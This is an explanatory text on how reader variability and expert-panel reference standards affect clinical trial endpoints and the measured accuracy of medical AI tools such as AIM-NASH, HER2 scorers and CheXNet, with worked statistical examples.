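In its 2018 guidance *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises sponsors to write down in advance how hospitals should take the scans and how readers should interpret them, usually in a document called an imaging charter. The FDA does not require central reading in every trial. The case for it is strongest when the hospital's doctors know which treatment a patient is receiving.

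### Local doctors and central readers

Several groups have tested whether central reading changes trial results. Amit, Mannino and colleagues (2011), in *Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials*, compared local and central readings in 27 trials. The hazard ratios from the two readings (the rate of progression or death in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group) had a correlation of about 0.95. Zhang, Chen and He (2013), in *Evaluation of Blinded Independent Central Review of Tumor Progression*, also pooled cancer trials to examine central review. A later, larger analysis of phase III trials in solid tumours found correlations of 0.90 or more for both progression and response rates, and no systematic bias.

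The hazard ratios can match even when the readings of individual patients often differ. If local doctors call progression too early equally often in both groups, the ratio barely changes. A high correlation alone would not rule out bias, because the correlation would also be high if local doctors favored every drug by the same amount. The finding of no systematic difference therefore matters more.

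These results are averages over many trials. In the same large analysis, local and central readings led to different conclusions about statistical significance in many individual trials. This is expected when a result is near the threshold, because a few changed readings are enough to move it across. Sponsors therefore have a reason to decide in advance which reading will count.

Response rates seem to depend more on who reads the scans than progression-free survival does. In smaller, earlier phase II trials, local doctors tend to report higher response rates than central readers do. Many of these trials have no control group, so comparing groups can't cancel out the difference.

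Central reading can also introduce an error. Suppose local doctors see progression in 40 of 100 patients at the first scan, and the central readers agree about 25 of them. The other 15 usually have no more study scans, because their doctors have already stopped or changed the treatment. The central analysis "censors" them, which treats them as if they would have done as well as the 60 patients who continue. If 24 of those 60 progress by the second scan, the estimated share of all patients still free of progression is 75% × 60% = 45%. But the 15 were probably worse off than the 60, since their doctors had already seen growth. If 12 of them had progressed by the second scan, the true figure would be 39%.

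*Exaggeration of PFS by blinded, independent, central review (BICR)* uses simulation to examine how central review can exaggerate progression-free survival (PFS). The comparison between treatments is distorted most when censoring is heavier in one group than the other, which can happen when doctors know who is on the new drug.

Central reading is expensive and usually agrees with local reading on average, so some statisticians would use it as an audit. *Testing of evaluation bias for progression free survival endpoint* proposes that central readers check the local readings for a sample of patients. The investigators then test whether the pattern of disagreement suggests unacceptable bias in the local readings, and pay for a complete central review only if it does.

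### Three pathologists and one liver trial

Errors in reading biopsies can greatly affect trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a common liver disease that doctors called nonalcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) until 2023. In MASH, fat accumulates in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The disease can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or death, but this takes years, so regulators accept changes in biopsies as early evidence that a drug works.

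Pathologists score the biopsy on a scale that the NASH Clinical Research Network published in 2005. They grade fat from 0 to 3, inflammation within the liver's lobules from 0 to 3, and ballooning (swelling of injured liver cells) from 0 to 2, and add the grades to get an activity score. They separately stage fibrosis, or scarring, from 0 to 4 (cirrhosis). A trial typically admits patients with an activity score of at least 4 and stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. It counts a patient as a responder if the steatohepatitis disappears and fibrosis doesn't worsen, or if fibrosis improves by at least one stage and the steatohepatitis doesn't worsen.

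*Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials* (Davison, Harrison and colleagues, 2020) tested this system on biopsies from EMMINENCE, a trial that had found no significant effect of an experimental diabetes-type drug on the liver tissue. One specialist had read each screening biopsy twice, first to decide whether the patient could enter the trial and later mixed in with the biopsies taken after 12 months. On the second reading, nearly a quarter of the admitted patients no longer qualified. For the paper, two more specialists read the 678 biopsies from 339 patients without knowing who had received the drug.

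The table sets their weighted kappas beside those of the network that devised the scale.

| Feature | Network, 2005 (32 biopsies) | Network, 2019 (446 patients) | EMMINENCE (678 biopsies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fibrosis | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The unweighted kappas were 0.40 and 0.37 for the two definitions of response. The specialists chose the same fibrosis stage in only 51% of comparisons, which is a serious problem when a patient counts as a responder after improving by one stage.

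Of the admitted patients, 46.3% did not meet the entry criteria according to at least one of the three specialists. As with the conflicts over mammograms, this figure would rise with more readers. But the specialists must have rejected an average of at least 15% of the patients each, so a few odd readings do not explain the figure.

The specialist who had chosen the patients read each screening biopsy twice. If the trial had used the first reading as the starting point and the second as the result, 16% of patients would have met the trial's main goal, and so counted as responders, without any change in their livers. Researchers running current trials expect a drug to raise the response rate by only 10 to 20 percentage points.

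Regression to the mean explains part of the 16%. A trial that admits only patients who score 4 or more lets in some whose score was too high by chance and turns away others whose score was too low, so the admitted group tends to score lower the next time. Davison and colleagues also suspect that the reader felt some pressure to let patients qualify, or scored the early biopsies more severely because they all came from untreated patients with suspected disease.

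In the team's simulations, unreliable entry readings and endpoints cut the power of a well-designed trial from over 90% to as low as 40%, close to the 44% in the worked example. The example's 80% reader is realistic, because in a trial where about 30% of patients respond, two independent readers with a sensitivity and specificity of 82 to 83% would have a kappa of about 0.38, similar to that of the EMMINENCE readers.

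The drug improved blood markers of liver injury but had little effect on biopsies, and its results were worst on the features that readers judged least consistently. Unreliable reading would produce this pattern even if the drug worked, but so might a drug that lowers the markers without healing the tissue. Rereading the same slides cannot show which explanation is right.

The European Medicines Agency later described the EMMINENCE figures as closer to a "worst case" than to the normal standard, in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). But pathologists outside the expert network do no better. *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease* compares how 150 patients' own hospital pathologists and two central specialists read the same biopsies. The hospital pathologists diagnosed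 steatohepatitis in 54% of patients and the specialists in 34%, and the two groups assigned the same fibrosis stage in only 43%.

### Panels and paired reading

One remedy is to use more readers. In the worked example, replacing the single reader with the majority vote of three equally accurate, independent readers would raise sensitivity and specificity from 80% to 89.6%. The trial would then need 137 patients per group instead of 253, compared with 79 if the readings were perfect.

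Real panels gain less, because their members tend to make the same mistakes. In a 2021 study that the EMA cites, two panels of three experts scored the same 100 biopsies. The weighted kappa between the panels was 0.71 for fibrosis, 0.51 for ballooning and 0.46 for inflammation, so even a panel's scores depend on which experts are on it.

Training has had mixed effects. In a 2011 experiment, pathologists reviewed example images and began using a scoring sheet with written criteria. Their agreement with their own earlier readings of ballooning rose from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.56. But Davison and colleagues cite a study in which training two pathologists did not improve their agreement with each other, and their kappa for ballooning afterwards was 0.18. Readers can each become more consistent in how they interpret the criteria without agreeing more with each other.

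If a pathologist reads the first biopsy at entry and the second a year later, any drift in the pathologist's standards looks like a change in the patient. Trials can avoid this by having the pathologist read both biopsies together at the end, without knowing which came first. The pathologist then applies the same standard to both, and an expectation that patients will improve cannot bias the reading in favour of the later one.

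Reading a patient's two biopsies together cannot help with entry, because investigators must decide whether to admit the patient before the second biopsy is taken. They can later discard the entry reading and use a fresh reading of the first biopsy as the baseline. EMMINENCE did this, so the 16% of false responses did not enter its published result, but the wrongly admitted patients stayed in the trial. In *Liver Biopsy*, a presentation on good practice, Harrison treats the number of readers, the timing and the training as separate choices that trials have made differently. Davison and colleagues found no evidence on which scheme is best.

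None of these remedies helps if the biopsy needle missed the disease. *Endpoints in NASH Clinical Trials* notes that the damage is unevenly spread through the liver, so two samples from one patient can differ. Even a perfect reader would report that difference as a change in the disease.

### AIM-NASH

PathAI, a company in Boston, built a tool called AIM-NASH to make the scoring more consistent. Its first models, trained on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, mark fat, inflammation, ballooned cells and scar tissue on a scanned slide. Further models, trained on scores from ten liver pathologists, turn the pattern of marks into the usual grades.

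During training, the scoring models estimated each pathologist's bias, such as a tendency to grade high, and the finished tool leaves these biases out. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates separate error rates for each reader. This approach can remove biases that differ between the ten pathologists but not a bias they all share.

In the main validation study of its tool, PathAI used 1,501 biopsies from three earlier drug trials. Two pathologists scored each biopsy and a third settled disagreements to set the reference standard. Eight other pathologists then scored the biopsies without the tool, with at least three reading each biopsy, and six more scored them with its help. The table gives each group's weighted kappa against the reference standard.

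| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The tool clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, where pathologists differ most, but made no real difference for fat and fibrosis. However, pathologists scoring alone are a weaker comparison than a panel, and trials that adopt the tool will use it with one pathologist in place of a panel. In an exploratory comparison with a panel's combined score, the tool performed slightly worse than the panel but within the margin PathAI had set in advance.

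With the tool, pathologists agreed almost perfectly on fibrosis, but their accuracy against the reference did not change. When several pathologists scored the same biopsies, their kappas for fibrosis were between 0.91 and 1 with the tool and between 0.09 and 0.74 without it.

Under the rules for using AIM-NASH, a pathologist who differs from the tool's score by one point on any feature still signs off on it, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only if they differ by two points. Pathologists differed from the tool by one point in 15 to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two in fewer than 2%, so the tool's score almost always stands. Its kappas were almost the same with or without a pathologist.

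The rule is hard to defend for fibrosis, where a single stage separates a responder from a non-responder. If AIM-NASH reads a patient's second biopsy as stage 2 and the pathologist believes it is still stage 3, the trial can record an improvement that its pathologist does not see. The rule keeps individual pathologists' habits out of the result but leaves the tool's errors in place. The EMA asked drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use the human scores for rejected slides. That check would not cover the far more numerous one-point differences.

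The tool gives identical scores when run again on the same image, but not always when a laboratory scans the slide again. Across three laboratories with the same model of scanner, it gave the same fibrosis stage 87% of the time. Pairs of pathologists agreed on the stage 62% of the time.

PathAI also re-scored finished trials with AIM-NASH alone. Two pathologists had already independently assessed one of them, a phase II trial of the drug resmetirom.

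| Scorer | Activity score fell by 2 or more: drug | Placebo | Steatohepatitis resolved, fibrosis no worse: drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pathologist | 56% | 26% | 25% | 6% |
| Second pathologist | 42% | 19% | 21% | 3% |
| AIM-NASH | 41% | 19% | 26% | 7% |

All three found a significant benefit on both measures, although the two pathologists were 14 points apart on the share of treated patients whose activity score improved. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the AIM-NASH scores gave a significant result. In a semaglutide trial, they showed a clearer dose-response relation but a smaller effect at the lower doses. The EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions. This is fair evidence that the tool does not make every drug look better, but a newly significant result does not show which scores were right, because nobody knows which patients had really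 improved.

The regulators' decisions rest mainly on the tool's agreement with pathologists, but patient outcomes would be better evidence. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, which describes the tool's development, reports that the tool's continuous scores predicted progression-free survival in patients with stage 3 and stage 4 fibrosis.

### What the regulators accepted

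On 27 February 2025, the EMA's medicines committee adopted an opinion allowing phase II and III trials to use AIM-NASH as an aid to a single central pathologist, both for admitting patients and for judging biopsy results. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable and accept or reject each score. The opinion covers one scanner model and the current, locked version of the software. It does not cover the judgement that a patient has progressed to cirrhosis, which regulators use in deciding on final approval.

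The committee also noted that AIM-NASH was about nine percentage points better than pathologists working alone at recognising patients whom the reference panel put in fibrosis stages 2 and 3, but about nine points worse at excluding other patients. A trial that relies on the tool may therefore admit more patients outside the intended stages.

The FDA followed on 8 December 2025, making AIM-NASH the first AI tool it has qualified for drug development. FDA (2025) says only that pathologists who used the tool matched expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did, and it states that the pathologist remains fully responsible for the final interpretation. Qualification means that any developer of a MASH drug can use the tool to support an application, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. PathAI (2025) announced the qualification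 under the tool's current name, AIM-MASH AI Assist.

In 2026, the debate has moved to which biopsy findings should define success in trials. In the interview *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality* (Joszt and Younossi, 2026), the liver specialist Zobair Younossi argues that fibrosis stage predicts death, but the disappearance of steatohepatitis does not once fibrosis is taken into account. He wants trials to define success by fibrosis. If he is right, AIM-NASH improved accuracy most on the features that matter least for survival, and its main contribution to fibrosis staging is consistency.

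Some doctors would rather avoid biopsy in patients with MASH. An analysis of the phase III trial of resmetirom, presented in November 2026, found that an early fall in liver fat on MRI predicted which patients would later show improvement on biopsy. Mantry (2026), in *Early Liver Fat Changes Predict Resmetirom Response in MASH*, estimates that noninvasive tests can already establish the severity of the disease about 95% of the time.

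But researchers still validate such tests against biopsy readings, and an imperfect reference can make even a perfect test look inaccurate. Davison and colleagues warned in 2020 that this could lead researchers to discard good tests as well as good drugs.

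## How the choice of panel changes an AI system's score

Regulators accepted AIM-NASH mainly because its scores agreed with those of expert pathologists. Another group of experts would have reached a somewhat different consensus, which would have changed the tool's measured agreement with the experts. Researchers can measure the size of this effect by changing the panel while keeping the cases and the tool's answers fixed.

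### One set of marks, many answer keys

Armato's group tested how the choice of panel changes a radiologist's score in *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009). Four chest radiologists independently marked nodules of 3 mm or more on 25 CT scans. Radiologist A marked 63, B marked 62, C marked 20 and D marked 54. The group then made a reference standard from every pair and every trio of radiologists, and scored the remaining radiologists against it. Depending on the rule, a lesion counted as a nodule if any panel member had marked it, if at least two of a trio had, or if all members had.

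Depending on the panel and the rule, the same 25 scans were counted as having between 15 and 89 nodules. Individual radiologists' sensitivities ranged from 20.2% to 100%. The table compares D's 54 marks with the readings of a panel of A, B and C.

| A lesion is a nodule if marked by | Nodules in the reference | Found by D | D's sensitivity | D's false positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 87 | 50 | 57.5% | 0.16 |
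| At least two | 42 | 34 | 81.0% | 0.80 |
| All three | 16 | 15 | 93.8% | 1.56 |

Requiring all three radiologists to agree leaves mostly obvious nodules. D finds nearly all of them, but its other 39 marks count as false positives. Two developers could therefore report sensitivities of 58% and 94% for the same software on the same scans.

The members of the panel matter as much as the rule. A's sensitivity was 100% against the nodules that both B and C had marked, but 82.5% against those that both B and D had marked. C marked so few lesions that any pair including C agreed on only 16 or 17 nodules, while the other pairs agreed on 40 to 42. This does not make C the worst reader, because C may have had a stricter idea of what a nodule is, and the study had no tissue samples to show whose idea was better.

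### Two panels for the same chest films

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether two panels would produce the same reference standard. Most of the team worked at Google Health, which develops AI for reading medical images. They divided nine radiologists into two groups and gave each of 1,100 chest X-rays to three radiologists from each group. The radiologists first looked for six findings independently. Each trio then discussed its disagreements anonymously in writing over two rounds.

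The team used Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, to measure how well the two trios agreed. The single-reader column compares one radiologist from each trio.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Positive if any reader says so | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a white or hazy patch in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
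| Oedema (fluid in the lungs), moderate or worse | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting improved on single readers for every finding, but two majority votes could still differ greatly. No method was best for all six findings, because readers disagreed about them for different reasons.

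Radiologists disagreed about fractures mainly because some of them missed them. When one radiologist pointed out a fracture, the others almost always accepted it. A majority vote works badly here because it overrules a reader who is alone in seeing the fracture. If three readers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting a subtle fracture, at least two will spot it 35% of the time, and at least one will spot it 78% of the time.

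The any-reader rule also includes every reader's false positives. If three readers each wrongly report a finding on 5% of normal films, independently of one another, the rule labels 14% of those films positive, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote. This does little harm with fractures if readers seldom report one that isn't there, but more with nodules and airspace opacities, where one reader's unusual interpretation is enough to label the film.

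Oedema is a matter of degree, so radiologists could see the same faint markings and disagree about whether they amounted to moderate oedema. Discussion lets three readers settle on a common threshold, which a vote does not, and this probably explains the rise from 0.30 to 0.44. A reader can also bring a measurement to the discussion. In one film, two radiologists thought the heart was normal until the third measured its width against the width of the chest and convinced them.

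Airspace opacities required interpretation, since a visible white patch can be infection, fluid or collapsed lung. Majority vote and discussion did equally well.

Agreement about nodules fell after discussion, from 0.37 to 0.33. The radiologists could answer "hedge" for this finding, and the second group often hedged on possible nodules instead of calling them absent. The team counted every hedge as a nodule, and this scoring decision caused part of the fall.

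Discussion brings the members of a panel closer to agreement, but two panels can still reach different conclusions. After discussion, the second group called more films positive than the first for every finding except fractures, by between 25 and 66 films per finding. On one film, members of each group disagreed about a pneumothorax, and the two groups settled on opposite answers. Software with a low threshold for calling a film positive would score better against the second group.

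Duggan and colleagues recommend the any-reader rule for fractures and, to a lesser extent, for pneumothorax. They suggest discussion with agreed thresholds for oedema and heart size. For nodules and types of opacity, they suggest a majority vote and say another kind of scan may be necessary. These recommendations aim to make the reference reproducible. The team had no CT scans to confirm the findings, so a method with a high alpha could still be consistently wrong.

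### HER2 scores and cell labels

In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) had twenty pathologists score 200 breast cancers with and without PathAI's HER2 scoring tool, an AI system. Five other experts provided the reference scores. The tool's measured accuracy was "highly dependent" on who was on the reference panel.

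The choice of panel can matter especially in HER2 scoring because experts disagree so often. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* cites studies in which pathologists' agreement on the four-point scale ranged from 28.8% to 94.2%. In the preprint of the PathAI study, *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, pathologists agreed less than 70% of the time on a significant fraction of the cases.

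Replacing one panel member can change a tool's score, as an invented example shows. Suppose five experts sort 200 slides into "no staining" and "some staining", and split three to two on 40 of them. The tool matches the majority on 150 of the other 160 slides and on 20 of the 40, so its accuracy is 85%. Now suppose a colleague with a different threshold replaces one expert, which reverses the majority on 12 of the 40 slides. The tool's accuracy rises to 91% if it shares the new member's threshold and gains all 12 slides, or falls to 79% if it has the opposite tendency and loses all 12.

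One way to avoid the problem is to compare models with each other instead of with a panel. Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy organisation, measured how often each pair of ten HER2 models from nine developers agreed, without defining a reference standard. The models had trouble with tumours that have little HER2, as pathologists do, according to Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped by HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds*. Such a comparison can show that models are not interchangeable, but not which one is right. ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models* quotes the researchers as saying that no universally accepted reference standard exists for these low levels. The researchers want benchmarks linked to patients' outcomes.

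The same readers can also produce a different reference when their working conditions change. In Olayinka's study of cell nuclei, the AI system matched the pathologists equally often whether or not they saw suggestions from other software, but many of their labels differed between the two conditions. The table shows the 5,188 pairs of answers that pathologists gave with and without the suggestions.

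| | Matched the AI system with suggestions | Did not match with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched without suggestions | 2,326 | 503 |
| Did not match without suggestions | 515 | 1,844 |

In 1,018 pairs (19.6%), the pathologist gave opposite answers the first and second time. The average stayed the same because the 515 gains and 503 losses almost cancelled out, but they might not for another system. A program that matched the new label every time a label changed would score almost 20 points higher against the labels given with suggestions than against those given without them.

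These figures do not show that the suggestions caused the changes. The pathologists always worked without suggestions first, so they had more experience the second time, and the study had no repeat reading under identical conditions. Some of the 19.6% is probably ordinary intra-reader variability.

### Who should be on the panel

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 318 studies from 2012 to 2022 that used a panel as the reference. Almost a third of the studies tested software. The median panel had three members, and 13% of the studies did not report panel size.

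Two readers are too few because they cannot settle a disagreement. In *Establishing a Gold Standard for Test Sets*, three expert radiologists independently read the mammograms of 314 women, 143 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within a year, and decided whether to recall each woman. Depending on the pair, two experts disagreed on 18 to 30% of the women with cancer and 29 to 42% of those without. With three experts there is always a majority on whether to recall, and at least two also agreed on the lesion's location for all but 21 women. The study recommends at least three independent experts, followed by a consensus.

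The same data show why a panel should not replace a known outcome without good reason. A majority of the experts would not have recalled 30 of the 143 women with cancer, so an AI system that flagged those 30 would have 30 false positives when scored against the panel. The study's reason for calling the panel's decision the fairer standard is that some cancers are invisible on the mammogram. That is reasonable for testing radiologists, who cannot report what the film does not show, but less so for software that may detect signs people overlook.

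Enlarging the panel beyond three experts may do little to reduce the error in a system's score. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated 1,944 combinations of conditions in which experts judged patients from the results of four imperfect tests. The average error in the measured accuracy of a fifth test was the same with two, three or ten experts. In one scenario with ten experts, a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 75% appeared to have a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 70%.

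This differs from the calculation in which a majority of three independent readers was a much better reference than one, because the simulated experts all saw the same four results. When those results were misleading for a patient, they misled all ten experts. Extra readers help with mistakes that readers make independently, such as missing a rib fracture, but do little when the image does not show the disease.

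In the simulation, giving the experts more accurate tests helped more than adding experts. For a test with a true sensitivity of 80%, the lowest estimated sensitivity was 48.5% when the experts' four tests were each 70% accurate, and 60.1% when each was 80% accurate. Developers who can afford either two more readers or a CT scan for each patient should therefore probably choose the scans if the abnormality is hard to see on film.

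Studies offer less guidance on panel members' expertise. In 63% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, all the panel members had the same specialty, and in 23% they had different ones. Members with different training may share fewer habits, but the review did not measure whether mixed panels were more accurate. Shamshoian and colleagues found that pathologists who scored HER2 more accurately on their own also made better decisions when they overruled the AI tool. This supports choosing panel members by test results rather than reputation. But the test also needs a reference, so it will favour people who agree with the panel that set it.

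Panel members should also work without seeing the AI system's answers. About 18% of the studies in the review gave the panel the result of the test being evaluated. Some investigators do this because experts diagnose better with more information, but it can also bias the reference towards the test. Suppose a system is wrong about 10 of 100 cases and an otherwise faultless panel accepts four of those wrong answers. The system's score rises from 90% to 94%. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding the result because it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

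### Vote, discussion or casting reader

The 318 studies turned their experts' opinions into one answer in several ways.

| How the panel reached its answer | Studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judged separately and a rule, such as a majority, combined their answers | 104 (33%) |
| Experts discussed every case | 86 (27%) |
| Experts judged separately, then discussed the cases on which they differed | 36 (11%) |
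| Experts judged separately and another expert decided the cases on which they differed | 26 (8%) |
| Unclear or not reported | 66 (21%) |

Each method of settling disagreements has a weakness. A vote overrules a reader who was the only one to notice something. Discussing every case can let a senior or forceful member decide, and leaves no record of how much the experts differed beforehand. A casting reader gives one person the decision in the hardest cases, as when one pathologist decided the disputed lesions in the German melanoma collection.

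Separate readings followed by discussion of the disagreements seem the best default. The separate readings show how divided the experts were, and the discussion can recover findings that most of them missed. Anonymous written comments reduce the influence of rank and let doctors avoid a meeting. They also work quickly, and in the chest film study the radiologists resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. Innolitics, a medical device consultancy, also advises companies to avoid oversized panels and unnecessary meetings, to reduce costs.

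A panel also needs instructions on how sure it must be before it counts a patient as diseased. In the simulation, the panel did so if it put the probability of disease above a set threshold. The typical error in the measured sensitivity was about 12 percentage points with a 20% threshold and about 7 with a 50% threshold. A low threshold puts many healthy people in the diseased group, so a test that correctly clears them appears to miss disease. Doctors often use a low threshold with patients because missing a serious disease is worse than a false alarm, but panel members who do the same in a study will make a good test look insensitive.

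### Cases the panel cannot settle

Some investigators drop the cases on which their experts disagree, which leaves the easier ones and raises the score.

*Fully automated artificial intelligence solution* reports a test of HER2 software on 120 slides. Five breast specialists scored the slides, and pairs of specialists agreed 72.4% of the time on average. The researchers used a score as the reference only if at least four specialists agreed on it, which left 92 slides. The software matched the reference on 92.1% of these.

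The score doesn't cover the other 28 slides, almost a quarter of the total. If the software matched a wider panel's answer on half of them, its agreement over all 120 slides would be about 83%. It would be 71% if the software matched none of them and 94% if it matched all.

Leaving out disputed cases can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose 80% of cases are clear and 20% are disputed. System X is right on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the disputed ones, and system Y is right on 93% and 80%. Over all cases, Y leads 90.4% to 88%. If the investigators drop the disputed cases, X leads 95% to 93%.

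Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly recommend against excluding slides on which specialists disagree. There is a respectable argument for excluding them, because if five specialists cannot agree on a slide, perhaps no answer is right, and marking the software wrong would be arbitrary. But a hospital cannot leave out such slides, because it does not have five specialists to identify them in advance. A developer who excludes them can fairly claim only that the software works on slides that specialists find clear.

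In *Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists labelled the findings described in 450 written chest X-ray reports, which the researchers used to test language models. A label needed at least four of the six votes, and the researchers excluded uncertain answers. They argue that the result preserves the natural variability between readers because nobody harmonised the answers, but only the individual votes preserve it. The final label is the same whether the vote was four to two or six to none.

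Investigators can instead keep every case and report scores according to how divided the panel was, as Elangovan's team did with chest X-rays. They can also ask each expert how likely disease is and use the probabilities in the analysis. Only 5% of the studies in the 2025 review recorded how certain the experts were, and some of those did so to exclude the uncertain cases. While methods for using these probabilities are being developed, publishing each expert's answer would let others recalculate the score under a different rule.

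### Readers and cases as samples

Many studies also ask how well readers perform with an AI system or beside one. The readers and cases in such a study are samples, and different readers or different cases would have given a different result. Multi-reader multi-case analysis takes both into account. If J readers each read the same N cancers, the variance of their average sensitivity is approximately

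R / J + C / N + E / (J × N)

where R is the variance between readers, C is the variance between cases (some cancers are harder to see than others), and E is everything else. A common mistake is to treat all J × N readings as independent, which ignores the fact that one reader made many of them.

The table assumes an average sensitivity of 80% and readers whose own sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (R = 0.0064, C = 0.06, E = 0.0936). The margins are for 95% confidence.

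| Readers | Cancers | Margin if all readings are treated as independent | Margin allowing for readers and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ±3.5 points | ±8.9 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | ±1.1 points | ±7.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | ±1.8 points | ±6.1 points |

With five readers, using 1,000 cancers instead of 100 barely narrows the true margin of error, because five people are still a small sample of the profession. Having 20 readers read the original 100 cancers narrows it more and takes fewer readings (2,000 instead of 5,000).

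Analyses usually treat the reference standard as fixed, although the panel is itself a sample of experts. In the lung nodule study, radiologist A's sensitivity varied by 17.5 points depending on which two colleagues had to agree on a nodule, and the usual margin of error does not include that variation. *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* cites a statistical paper that suggests resampling the panel, which means recalculating the score with many different combinations of experts. This takes little extra work if the investigators kept the separate readings. But resampling can only reveal differences among the experts who took part, and it does not remove the shared errors that raise an AI system's score.

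### What regulators and guidelines ask for

In its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, the FDA recommends multi-reader multi-case studies and asks companies to explain how they established the reference standard, including who the experts were and how they combined the experts' readings. The agency's iMRMC software analyzes these studies, including those with yes-or-no answers. Olayinka used it in 2026 and describes it as the FDA's current tool for these analyses.

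The 2024 CLAIM checklist calls for similar explanations. According to Olayinka, current reporting guidance emphasises the labellers' qualifications, the differences between them, missing labels, and checks on whether the results hold under different assumptions. These are requirements for disclosure, so a study that used two readers and discarded every case they disagreed on could meet them by reporting that it did this.

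The College of American Pathologists contributes mainly by defining the categories. It publishes the HER2 rules with the American Society of Clinical Oncology, and the five specialists who applied those rules to the 120 slides still often disagreed. The College's 2026 guideline recommends calibration slides and shared criteria to practising pathologists. These would also suit a reference panel, provided that the panel does not calibrate on the cases it will later label.

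This evidence does not settle how large a panel should be or how it should decide. Kellerhuis and colleagues found no established guidance on the best design, and note that the STARD checklist does not cover panels in detail. They want authors to report the number and specialties of the experts, what information the experts saw, including whether they saw the result of the test, and how the panel reached its decision. Other researchers are preparing a reporting guideline for expert panels.

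If developers tested their systems on a shared reference collection, every system would be scored against the same panel, so differences between panels would not affect comparisons. Friends of Cancer Research's *Considerations for Developing Reference Data Sets for Digital Pathology Biomarkers* proposes that developers lock their models before testing them on such a collection and never use it for training. Otherwise, developers could adjust their software to the panel's habits, raising the software's score without improving its diagnoses.

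## Comparing AI systems with readers

Developers who call an AI system "expert-level" have usually scored the system and some readers against the same reference standard and found similar scores. If that reference is a set of expert readings, "expert-level" means that the system agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another.

### CheXNet and four radiologists

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that their system detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The Stanford team trained it on 98,637 films from a public collection. Another team's software, rather than radiologists, had labelled the films by searching their original reports for 14 findings. A film counted as positive if the software found pneumonia in its report and as negative otherwise, even if the report described a dense patch of lung without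 naming pneumonia.

Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years' experience independently labelled 420 test films. They did not know the patients' histories or how common pneumonia was in the collection. The team scored each radiologist and the system by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that match the reference. For two readers, F1 is twice the number of films both call positive, divided by their total number of positive calls. If each calls 50 films positive and 20 of those films are the same, F1 is 0.40.

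The team scored each radiologist against each of the other three and the system, then averaged the four results. It scored the system against the four radiologists in the same way. The system scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, but one radiologist scored 0.442.

F1 is the same whichever reader serves as the reference, so the published averages can be used to calculate how well the radiologists agreed with each other. The four radiologists' averages cover 16 comparisons, whose F1 scores add up to 6.18. Four of these comparisons were with CheXNet, and their scores add up to 1.74, an average of 0.435. The remaining 4.44 counts each of the six pairs of radiologists twice, so the average F1 between two radiologists was 0.37. CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists somewhat better than they agreed with each other, but agreement was poor in both cases.

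A system can achieve this without being any better at recognising pneumonia. Suppose two radiologists rank the films in the same order of suspicion, but one calls the top 30 positive and the other the top 90. Their F1 with each other is 60/120 = 0.50. A system that ranks the films in the same order and calls the top 60 positive has an F1 of 0.67 with the first radiologist and 0.80 with the second. Its scores are higher only because its threshold lies between theirs.

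Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that neither the radiologists nor the system had a side view of the chest or the patient's history. The study also had no laboratory tests or follow-up, so it could not show who had pneumonia.

### The PANDA challenge

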